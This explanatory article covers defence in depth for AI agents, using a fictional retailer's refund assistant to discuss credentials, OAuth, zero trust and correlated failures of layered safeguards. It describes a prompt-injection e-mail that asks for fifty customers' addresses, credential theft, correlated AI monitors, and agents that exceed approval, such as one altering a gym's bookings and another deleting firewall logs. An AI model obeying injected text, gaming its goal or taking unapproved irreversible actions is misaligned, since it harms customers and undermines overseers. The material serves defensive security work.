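# Defence in depth for AI agents: how authentication, device protection and restricted permissions limit damage

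## AI agents, credentials and permissions: the basic terms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often many in a row, through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending mail. Organisations use agents to manage calendars, write software and answer customers. When something goes wrong, an agent can use the same abilities to read records it should not see, change them wrongly or send them to a stranger. Defence in depth is a long-standing approach in computer security that combines several different controls so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to serious harm.

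*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and warns against ever giving them broad or unrestricted access. US federal documents since autumn 2026 use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September. The new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

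### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its input, called the context, contains the developer's instructions, the request, a description of each available tool and the results of earlier steps. To act, the model writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to use in a format that software can parse. An ordinary program around the model reads the call, runs the matching function and adds the result to the context. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or stops for some other reason. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents similarly, as models that call tools in a loop for a person who has stated a task in plain language.

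Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a tool's description and its result, but never the code that produces the result. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, also places execution "on the application side".

A model therefore has no access of its own. Without tools it can still write "I have refunded your order", but no money moves. If the surrounding program holds an administrator's password for the order database, the same model can cause every order to be deleted. What an agent can do depends on its tools and the credentials behind them. Some of these tools may run outside the organisation. Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the customer's software only switches the tool on and reads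 the result.

### Principals, credentials and two kinds of check

In computer security, a principal is any person, agent or program that a system can identify and grant access to. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". Accountability is one reason to make each agent a separate principal with its own keys, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. If an agent uses a clerk's login, the activity log records the agent's actions under the clerk's name, and the organisation cannot block one without blocking the other.

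A credential is what a principal presents to prove its identity or its right to act. It may be a password, a cryptographic key or a digital token that a service issues to grant access, usually with limits on time and scope. Authentication means checking who or what is making a request. Authorization means deciding whether that principal may do what it asks.

Some standards use these words more narrowly. In the digital identity *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), authentication involves a subscriber proving control of something such as a password or key, and the credential is the record that binds that password or key to the subscriber's identity. Discussing AI agents requires the wider senses. Saltzer and Schroeder's earlier definition of authentication allows for them because it covers a person "or other agent external to the protection system".

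A service may recognise an agent beyond doubt and still refuse its request. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that having a tool on its list does not give an agent permission to use it. They also distinguish four related terms. Authority is the whole range of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce, while a permission covers one specific operation. A grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive step to proceed or widens the grant.

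### One refund, from e-mail to database

A fictional retailer with 200,000 customers runs a refund assistant, an agent that reads customer e-mail, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for her £40 back. The table shows the steps from her message to the changed record and the reply.

| What happens | Principal making the request | Credential | Authentication check | Authorization check |
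|---|---|---|---|---|
| The e-mail arrives | The customer, or someone using her address | None that the retailer issued | The mail server can test which domain sent the message, but not who typed it | Anyone may write to the refunds address |
| The assistant's program fetches the e-mail | Refund assistant | Mailbox token | The mail service verifies the token | May this assistant read the refunds mailbox? |
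| The program sends the context to the model | Refund assistant | Key for the model vendor's service | The vendor verifies the key | May this account use this model? |
| The model proposes a look-up of order 48213 and the program runs it | Refund assistant | Order-system token | The order system verifies the token | May this assistant read orders? |
| The model proposes a £40 refund and the program runs it; the order system pays and changes the record from "paid" to "refunded" | Refund assistant | Order-system token | The order system verifies the token | May this assistant issue refunds of this size? |
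| The model proposes a reply and the program sends it | Refund assistant | Mailbox token | The mail service verifies the token | May this assistant send mail from the refunds address? |

Many agents connect to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), notes that MCP relies on OAuth for authorization. OAuth is an existing standard for issuing and delivering access tokens.

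Once the e-mail has arrived, every check concerns the assistant. The order system verifies that the request comes from the refund assistant and that the assistant may issue refunds. No check in the table establishes that whoever wrote the e-mail placed order 48213, or that the kettle was broken. The model has to judge both, unless the retailer writes code that, for example, compares the sender's address with the one on the order. OpenAI advises developers to take such work away from the model where they can. If the program already has the order number, perhaps because the customer picked the order from a menu, the program should supply it and the refund tool should have no order-number field, so that the model cannot enter the wrong one.

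### Three sources of damage

An attacker can cause damage through the refund assistant by using a stolen credential or by steering the agent, but damage can also happen without an attacker. A control that works well against one of these three threats may do nothing about another.

Theft is the most familiar threat to an agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief who copies the refund assistant's order-system token can send requests straight to the order system. The system accepts them because the token is genuine and the actions are permitted, and the log attributes each request to the assistant. Any caution the model learned in training can't prevent this, because the requests never pass through the model.

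Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker does not need to steal the agent's credential. An attacker might write to the retailer's refunds address about a late parcel and add that, for quality control, the assistant must look up the last fifty orders and include the delivery addresses in its reply. The model reads that sentence in the same context as the retailer's own instructions. If it complies, it looks up the orders and sends the reply using the assistant's valid tokens, and authentication correctly identifies the refund assistant as the sender.

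A filter that removed every instruction from incoming text would stop this, but it would also stop the agent from doing much of its job. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that agents need to take new instructions from what they read. A tool's documentation is meant to change how an agent behaves, and an agent summarising one problem report may properly follow a reference to another. In their account, whether an instruction is a useful adjustment or an attack depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and present agents have poor information about where instructions come from. They describe eleven attacks on agent products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT's Operator and Claude Code, partly to show that the attackers needed no sophisticated technical tools.

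Agents can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not undo. The directorate's notice relays a press report and gives few technical details, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. The case illustrates specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The retailer could have the same problem if it told its assistant to close every complaint within the day, because paying a doubtful claim closes it faster than asking for a photograph. A detector of hostile text would not catch either problem,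 because neither involves an attack.

### How an agent differs from a fixed program and from an employee

A conventional refund program takes an order number from a web form, checks the date of purchase and pays the refund. An engineer can list every database call the program could make before it runs, and set its permissions from that list. The refund assistant might make the same calls for one e-mail, but if the next customer has forgotten her order number, it might search by surname and open six strangers' orders before finding hers. According to Zhou and Zhang, permissions are harder to set for agents because the code of a conventional system fixes the possible sequence of calls, whereas an agent composes its sequence at run time, and two routes to the same goal may need different permissions.

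Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions at installation, and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent has no such code to inspect. When someone tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project, the agent needs only access to that page and write access to the comment box, not the rest of the user's session. If the person then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its context already contains text that strangers wrote. Least privilege is the rule that a principal holds only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. This rule is hard to apply when nobody has stated the task yet. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to apply it to agents in February 2026, as an open question.

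The model is also probabilistic, so the same input can lead to different actions. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that guards access and refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred such requests has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who learns from the refusals should do better.

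The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that organisations should secure them within their existing frameworks. This seems right for the services that receive an agent's requests, because an order system can verify a token and refuse a refund in the same way whether a script or a model requested it. It is harder to decide in advance which requests the order system should refuse.

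An agent can work much faster and on a larger scale than a new member of staff, although managers sometimes treat it as one. A clerk who opened one customer record a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 417 working days to get through the retailer's 200,000 customers. At one look-up a second, the refund assistant would need about 56 hours, and ten copies working at once would finish within a single shift. Colleagues might notice what the clerk was doing, but the agencies warn that an agent can work faster than people can monitor it.

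A clerk who steals also knowingly risks dismissal and prosecution, whereas an agent has no job or liberty to lose. The refund assistant can be a unit of accountability in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, meaning that the log attributes actions to its name, even though no person answers for those actions. The agencies therefore advise organisations to settle in written policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They add that when several agents contribute to one decision, fragmentary logs can make it hard to establish which of them caused an error.

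### Inside a secure environment

A secure environment is a network or set of machines whose entrances, users and software the organisation controls. Firewalls, staff logins and lists of approved software keep out strangers who hold no credential. They do little to restrict the refund assistant, because the retailer itself installed it inside. Entry checks decide only whether a principal may come in. If the order system then accepts any request from inside the network, nobody has decided what that principal may read, change or send.

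An attacker who uses prompt injection does not need to break in either. The retailer's mail server accepts the hostile e-mail because the assistant is meant to read mail from strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore describe a compromised agent as an insider threat, since it can use legitimate access to copy data out or disable defences while appearing to work normally.

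They illustrate the point with an invented company whose agent sorts customer-support tickets. The company adds an outside supplier's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions, so it can still call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. A stronger check at the point of entry would not stop these later steps, because the attacker is already inside the system.

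## What defence in depth means and when extra layers help

In the agencies' hypothetical support-ticket case, the company checked permissions at start-up but had few other safeguards if that check failed. Defence in depth means adding such safeguards. NIST's glossary defines it as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across several layers of an organisation. In Oman's more direct definition, included in Fraunhofer's collection of national definitions, *Defence in Depth*, the layers exist "to guard against failure of a single security component".

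The Omani wording suggests a practical test, which is to ask of each control what would still prevent serious harm if it failed. Suppose the retailer filters incoming e-mail for hidden instructions, and the program that sends the assistant's replies rejects any message containing more than one delivery address. If the filter misses the e-mail that asks for the last fifty orders, the sending program still blocks the reply.

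### Redundancy, perimeters and zero trust

Redundancy, in the narrow sense, means running several copies of one control, which protects against random breakdowns but not against weaknesses in the control's design. If the retailer runs its mail filter on two servers, the filter keeps working when one crashes. But a hostile sentence that gets past one copy also gets past the other, because both run the same code.

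The support-ticket case illustrated a different limitation, that of a single strong perimeter. In NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) write that attackers who breach a perimeter can then move through the network unhindered.

Their alternative is zero trust, a term that John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester. Under zero trust, a system never trusts a request merely because of where it comes from, so a request from the office network must meet the same requirements as one from a café. A policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, and a policy enforcement point, placed between the requester and the resource, enforces the decision. The decision can depend on the requester's identity, past behaviour and device state, as well as the time of the request. Access to one resource does not automatically give access to another.

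Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain where these checks belong. Everyone who passes the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have passed it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible. For the retailer, this means checking the refund assistant's requests at the order system and again at the mail service, instead of once at the edge of the network.

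Zero trust and defence in depth overlap, but an organisation can adopt zero trust without having much defence in depth. For example, the retailer could check every request at every resource and still let one administrator account control all the checks. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero trust architecture. They also say their principles do not cover anonymous public or consumer-facing processes, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on customers. This limit matters for the refund assistant because the order system can strictly check each request the assistant makes, but the text that prompted the request came from someone outside the organisation.

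### Making an incident less likely or less costly

Some layers make an incident less likely, and others limit the damage it causes. Expected loss is the probability of an incident multiplied by its blast radius, which is everything that could be read, changed or sent with the agent's access. Calculating the loss therefore requires putting a price on the blast radius.

Suppose the retailer faces a 5 per cent chance each year that an attacker takes control of the refund assistant, and that each exposed customer record costs £5 in notices and compensation. If the assistant can read all 200,000 records, the worst case is £1 million and the expected loss is £50,000 a year. A mail filter that stops half of these attacks reduces the expected loss to £25,000. Without the filter, a limit that cuts the assistant off after 2,000 records reduces it to £500. Both controls together reduce it to £250.

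The limit does better with these invented figures, but a less effective limit would do worse. The limit also reduces the worst-case loss, an advantage that depends less on the exact figures. With the filter alone, the retailer can still lose £1 million in one incident, which might matter more to a small company than the yearly average. The formula assumes that an attacker uses all the available access, so it overstates the loss from one who wants only a single refund.

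*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (NIST, 2022) ranks such measures in order of preference. Designers should first try to remove a hazard, then change the design to reduce the frequency or severity of losses, then add protective devices, then warn operators, and lastly use procedures and training. For the refund assistant, removing the search-by-surname function is therefore preferable to adding a program that monitors how the assistant uses it, because a deleted function needs no monitoring and cannot be misconfigured.

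### The arithmetic of layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers "and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is the product of their failure rates. Three layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Layers are independent if the failure of one makes the others no more or less likely to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate why this matters with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always failed in the same cases, which would make nine of them useless.

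Most real systems lie between these extremes. Suppose a common cause disables all three layers 2 per cent of the time, while each layer's overall failure rate remains 10 per cent. In the other 98 per cent of cases, each layer fails independently about 8.2 per cent of the time (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 ≈ 0.10). All three then fail together about 2.05 per cent of the time (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³). This is about twenty times the rate for fully independent layers, but testing each layer separately would still show a 10 per cent failure rate.

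| Arrangement, with each layer failing 10% of the time | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| One layer | 10% |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a common cause that disables all of them 2% of the time | 2.05% |
| Four layers, all exposed to that common cause | 2.004% |
| Three layers, with the common cause reduced to 1% | 1.07% |
| Three layers exposed to the 2% common cause, plus a fourth that fails independently of them | 0.2% |

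A fourth layer of the same kind barely reduces the rate at which all the layers fail together, because that rate cannot fall below the rate of a cause of failure they all share. Halving the rate of the shared cause nearly halves the rate of joint failure, and adding a fourth layer that does not share the cause reduces the rate of joint failure to a tenth.

Repeated attempts make a breach more likely, whether access is guarded by a stack of layers or a single model. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The retailer's refunds address accepts mail from anyone, so an attacker can easily send a thousand attempts. Attempts may also depend on one another. If a faulty setting switches off all three layers for a week, every attack sent that week gets through.

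### Common causes in agent systems

When one cause disables several protections at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They often describe it with the beta factor, the probability that when one protection has failed, a common cause has disabled the others too. In the example above, the beta factor is 2 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 20 per cent.

A shared administrator credential is one such cause. If the same login controls the mail filter, the limits in the order system and the program that sends replies, a thief who steals it can turn all three off. A single misconfiguration can also disable all three controls if an engineer, for a test, sets them to record violations without blocking them and then forgets to change the setting back.

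The common cause of failure most specific to AI agents is using the same model to act and to check the action. For example, the retailer might use a second copy of the assistant's model to check whether each proposed reply is safe. If both copies read a customer's e-mail, a sentence in it that causes the first to include other people's addresses may also cause the second to approve the reply.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem when one family of models writes software, defends it and tests it. Because the models share blind spots, the builder introduces a flaw, the defender overlooks it and the tester never looks for it. The concern is older than language models. Knight and Leveson had people independently write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures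 were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial shared failure. In a larger study of twelve models and 224 problems by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Using different authors or different models does not guarantee different mistakes. Some problems are harder than others for everyone, and this alone can make separate programs fail together.

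### The argument for layering, premise by premise

Adding layers of defence reduces harm if no single control is reliable enough, the controls fail for different reasons, and serious harm requires several of them to fail.

**No single control is reliable enough.** For controls that depend on a language model, Dung and Mai cite the International AI Safety Report 2025, which concluded that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. Fixed rules can be more reliable. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that organisations should start with controls outside the model that always give the same answer to the same request, because an attacker cannot persuade them to make an exception. AWS sells such controls, but the argument does not depend on its products. If the retailer's order system refuses every refund above £100, it will refuse £101 whatever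 the e-mail says. This rule enforces its limit almost perfectly, but it would not stop a hundred fraudulent refunds of £99, so it cannot prevent all serious harm on its own.

**Extra layers help more when the controls fail for different reasons.** Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 written descriptions of agent actions, 560 of which a control should block. One control was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The others were language models that judged each action. Two of these judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2 per cent, but would have missed only 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent. Yang also paired one of the two judges with the rules, which alone missed 13.4 per cent. That pair missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected from independent errors.

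Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Two independent layers score 2, and two equally accurate layers that always fail together score 1. The two judges score ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. When Yang counted an action as stopped only if the control blocked it outright, every pair of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, while the rules paired with any one judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1. Choosing judges from different vendors made little difference.

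A control's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught none of the dangerous actions that groups of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions, still caught a few that such groups had missed. This fits Dung and Mai's theoretical argument that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one if its failures overlap less with those of the other safeguards.

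Yang's preprint has one author and did not test an attacker who adapted to the controls, although an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Yang cautions that finding no correlation between rules and judges does not prove independence. On one set of cases, mostly about cloud services, the rules missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions, and a control that weak adds little even if its errors are independent. The results are therefore better evidence that similar checkers make the same errors than that different kinds of checkers fail independently.

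The scoring also depended on how doubtful cases were counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch. The study had no human reviewer, so it couldn't settle which way of counting was right. Likewise, the cases that the retailer's checker refers are stopped only if someone there reads them.

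**Serious harm requires several failures.** This is the easiest premise for organisations to get wrong, because a long list of controls may contain only one that applies to a given attack. The table below shows how five controls that the retailer might use apply to the three sources of damage described earlier.

| Control | Stolen order-system token | Prompt injection | The agent's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
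| Training the model to resist hostile instructions | No effect, since the thief never uses the model | May prevent it | Little effect |
| Filter on incoming e-mail | No effect | May prevent it | No effect |
| Token that works only from the assistant's own server | May prevent its use elsewhere | No effect | No effect |
| Order system refuses refunds above £100 | Limits each payment | Limits each payment | Limits each payment |
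| Order system stops after 200 look-ups an hour | Limits records read | Limits records read | Limits records read |

The retailer has five controls, but only one of them might stop a thief from using a stolen token at all. If that one fails, the thief can read 200 records an hour until someone notices. The last two controls work against all three sources of damage because they sit in the order system, which every request must reach.

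In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) makes this point more generally. Chu divides agent systems into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and argues that a control confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This argument depends on a clean division between layers, which real attacks often cross. Chu also sorts 116 papers by layer and by how quickly an attack takes effect. Of the 28 combinations, seven had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. One author did the sorting, and because the search left out most industry reports, the gaps concern published research more than deployed products.

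Published advice often blurs the difference between covering more threats and adding a second control against the same threat. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* describes four layers, each addressing failures the others cannot fully cover: the model, runtime safety tools such as content filters, the application's own permissions and workflows, and what users learn about the system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, similarly describes layers as complements, not substitutes. Both are good reasons to use several types of control. But where only one layer covers a failure, no other control can catch what it misses, and the multiplication of failure rates does not apply. For instance, telling customers that they are writing to an AI system is useful, but it will not stop an attacker from using a stolen token.

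The argument for layering therefore holds only when at least two controls guard against a serious harm and no single event would disable both. An organisation has to check this for each such harm.

### Complexity and false confidence

Every added control is more software, with its own settings, faults and access. If the retailer hires an outside service to scan its e-mail for hostile instructions, that service will read every customer's message, and an attacker who breaks into it can get those messages without compromising the assistant. NIST quotes the engineer O. Sami Saydjari on a half-joking maxim that risk can only be "moved around". Saydjari does not think this is always true, but he warns that changing a design often makes risk reappear in an unexpected part of the system.

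This objection applies more to piling up controls than to depth itself. NIST requires a protective mechanism to be small and simple enough to assess, impossible to bypass or tamper with, and always in operation. A refund limit written in a few lines of the order system can meet those conditions. A language model that judges whether a refund seems reasonable is too complex to meet them, although it may catch fraud that the limit allows. Reducing what the agent can do avoids the conflict because it makes the system both safer and simpler.

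False confidence is harder to answer, because it can lead to extra controls increasing the expected loss. Suppose the retailer has one control that fails against 10 per cent of attacks and limits refunds to £100, so it expects to lose £10 per attack. It adds two more controls with the same failure rate and multiplies the three rates to get 0.1 per cent. It therefore raises the refund limit to £1,000, expecting to lose £1 per attack. If the three controls share the 2 per cent common cause from the earlier example, the expected loss is actually about £20.50 per attack, roughly double what it was with one control and the lower limit.

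The retailer can partly address this problem by following Yang's advice to choose controls that work in different ways, test them together and count the cases that all of them miss. Such a test would have revealed the overlap between the judges, but it is less likely to reveal rare common causes of failure, such as a stolen administrator login, which may never occur during a test. To find those, the retailer has to trace who can change each control and what each one depends on. Until it has done so, adding a layer is not a good reason to relax other limits.

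### What the six agencies recommend

The most authoritative official advice on layering defences for agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026. The agencies sort the dangers into five categories.

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its work requires, or when someone impersonates it.
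- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only once.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways, deceive people or follow an attacker.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components, through which one fault can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish why an agent acted or which part of the system caused an error.

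A single incident often involves several categories of risk. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Misjudging the request is a behaviour risk, but the agent can delete the logs only because it has permissions that patching does not require.

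The agencies advise organisations to use several overlapping controls and never rely on just one. They want controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including user input, tool calls and the model itself. They recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict limits on what one agent may pass to another. The appendix adds credentials that expire when a job is complete. The agencies also recommend sandboxes, human approval for high-impact actions and the ability to restore a system to an earlier state. Many of these measures limit the damage from an incident, so they are still useful when prevention fails.

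Some of the recommended layers are AI agents. The agencies suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and groups of agents that approve actions of moderate risk. Yang's measurements suggest that these checks will add less protection than you would expect from their number if the agents use similar models. For high-stakes actions, the agencies require a person's approval as well as agreement among the agents, which at least adds a different kind of checker.

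Even with these layers, the agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, partly because knowledge of the threats is incomplete and existing catalogues may miss attacks unique to agents. Tests of agents are also limited, because results can change after minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies say these limitations can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also expect the five types of risk to interact, and to become harder to predict and contain as agents gain authority. Until practice matures, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They add that simplifying or abolishing a repetitive task might be better than giving it to an agent.

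The document offers expert advice. It reports no failure rates for its controls and does not compare organisations that followed the advice with those that did not. The retailer can use it to decide which weaknesses to look for, but not to estimate how much any one layer would reduce its losses.

Taken literally, the advice would also rule out the current refund assistant, because it pays out money and reads customers' addresses. The agencies recommend starting with limited access and expanding it only as evaluation supports doing so. The retailer could begin with an assistant that sorts incoming e-mail and drafts replies, while clerks look up orders and issue refunds.

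## Authentication: proving which person, agent or program is asking

Even an assistant that only sorts e-mail and drafts replies needs a credential for the mailbox, and the clerks who issue the refunds need their own. A request to the order system can involve a person, an agent and a running program, and each requires a different kind of proof. A clerk can type a password or touch a fingerprint reader. For the retailer, an agent is mainly an entry in a register, with an owner and a list of permissions. A program running on some machine opens the network connection, so that program has to supply any proof of the agent's identity.

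### People: passwords, one-time codes and passkeys

The assistant's security depends on how well the retailer's administrator logins are protected, because an attacker who logs in as an administrator can raise the refund limit or create a new token for the order system.

A password is a secret that a person shares with a site, and it works for anyone who learns it. One-time codes add a second secret, a key stored in an app on the person's phone. The app combines the key with the current time to produce a six-digit code that changes about every half minute. This stops an attacker who found the password in a leaked database, but it does not stop phishing, in which the attacker lures the person to a copy of the login page. When the person types their password and code into the copy, the attacker's software enters both on the real site within seconds, and the real site opens a session for the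 attacker. Some sites instead send a request to the phone for the person to approve by tapping "allow". NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes how attackers overwhelm people with these requests until they approve one.

A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of cryptographic keys that the person's device or password manager creates for one site. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays with the person. At login the site sends a random number, the person unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The site checks the signature with the public key.

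The browser provides the protection against phishing. When a page asks for a passkey, the browser checks the domain it has loaded and offers only passkeys that belong to that domain. It also adds the page's address to the data that the device signs. On a copy of the login page at a slightly different address, the browser finds no passkey to offer, even if the administrator does not notice the misspelt name. If the attacker still obtained a signature there, the real site would reject it because it covers the wrong address.

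Passkeys still leave gaps. If the site accepts a password as a fallback, an attacker will ask for the password instead. After login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the person logged in, and anyone who copies the cookie can usually use it. Neither passwords nor one-time codes protect someone who types them into an attacker's page. Codes do stop an attacker who has only the password, so *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Biometric Update's report from the Authenticate 2026 conference, is too harsh on codes when it describes both methods as "known not to work".

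None of this applies to the customer who e-mails about her kettle, because she never logs in. The retailer could have the assistant reply with a link to the shop's login page, and have the order system release the £40 only after she signs in to the account that holds order 48213.

### Whose name the agent uses

The refund assistant could access the order system using a clerk's login, a service account (an account for software that belongs to no person) shared with other programs, or its own identity.

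| Arrangement | What the order system can tell | What the retailer can cancel separately |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses a clerk's login | Someone or something with the clerk's login sent the request | Nothing: cancelling the login also locks out the clerk |
| The assistant shares a service account with the stock and delivery programs | One of three programs sent the request | Nothing: cancelling the account stops all three |
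| The assistant has its own identity | The refund assistant sent the request | The assistant's access, while the clerk and the other programs carry on |

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent uses the clerk's login, nobody reading the log can tell whether she made a request herself, left it to the agent, or set a task that the agent completed in a way she did not expect. She may have to answer for refunds she never saw. She can also plausibly deny refunds she did make, which matters in a fraud inquiry.

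A shared service account at least means the refund assistant doesn't have to use the clerk's login. However, the account needs every permission that any of its programs needs, so the assistant would gain access to stock levels and delivery routes because other programs on the account use them.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking the agent to the person or system that operates it. AWS similarly recommends running agents under service identities separate from human ones. People still run agents under their own logins because it is quick. A clerk can install an agent on her laptop and have it working under her account within minutes, and the agent can then do almost everything she can do.

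Separate identities need upkeep. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group on digital identity, planned to extend its list of identity risks to AI agents but concluded that agents needed their own. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the group's reasons include that agents can exist for seconds, have no fixed location and are easy to copy in large numbers. An identity may remain after its agent is gone, and attackers can exploit the unused credentials. An agent can also gain new abilities while its level of trust stays the same, which Kantara calls "identity drift". If the retailer runs ten copies of its assistant during the Christmas rush, it has to decide whether they are one principal or ten. A single name keeps the permissions simple, but the retailer then needs a separate label for each copy to find and stop one that misbehaves.

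The retailer has even less control over other people's agents. A customer might give her shopping agent the password to her account, and the login would look ordinary to the retailer. NIST expects this sharing to continue in consumer services unless the secure method is also easy. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passkeys, is looking at authenticators that link agents to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

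### How a program obtains and uses an OAuth token

Suppose the retailer wants its assistant to track parcels through a courier's remote MCP server (one that clients reach over a network). The courier could issue a permanent key, which an engineer would paste into the assistant's settings. With OAuth, a manager can instead grant access without giving the assistant her password, and the assistant receives a token that soon expires. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual OAuth sequence, which would run as follows for the courier.

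1. The assistant's program calls the courier's server without a token. The server refuses and points to its authorization server, which issues the tokens.
2. The program registers there, unless the authorization server already has its details, and names the callback address where it wants to receive the answer.
3. The program generates a random secret, called the verifier, and computes a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly reverse. It opens the manager's browser at the authorization server and passes along the scrambled version, its own identifier, the callback address and a random value called the state.
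4. The manager logs in. A consent page shows her which program is asking for access and, if the server follows good practice, where the answer will go. She approves.
5. The authorization server sends her browser to the callback address with a code that works once and the same state value, which lets the program match the answer to its own request.
6. The program sends the code and the original verifier to the authorization server. The server scrambles the verifier, compares the result with the version it received earlier, and returns an access token.
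7. The program attaches the token to each request. The courier's server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that it is meant for this server, and that it covers the requested action.

This use of a verifier is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser cannot use it without the verifier. Programs on a user's own machine especially need this protection because they have nowhere safe to keep a permanent password.

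The surrounding program adds the token after the model has written its call, so the token doesn't have to enter the model's context. If it stays out, a hostile e-mail cannot cause the model to reveal it.

The assistant needs a shorter procedure for the retailer's own order system, because no manager is present when it handles e-mail at three in the morning. It proves its own identity to the retailer's authorization server and receives a token directly.

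### What a shorter lifetime achieves

A key that lasts 90 days stays usable 8,640 times as long as a token that lasts 15 minutes. At one look-up a second, a thief with a fresh 15-minute token could read 900 customer records before it expired. With the 90-day key, the thief could read all 200,000 in about 56 hours, and the key would still work for most of the 90 days.

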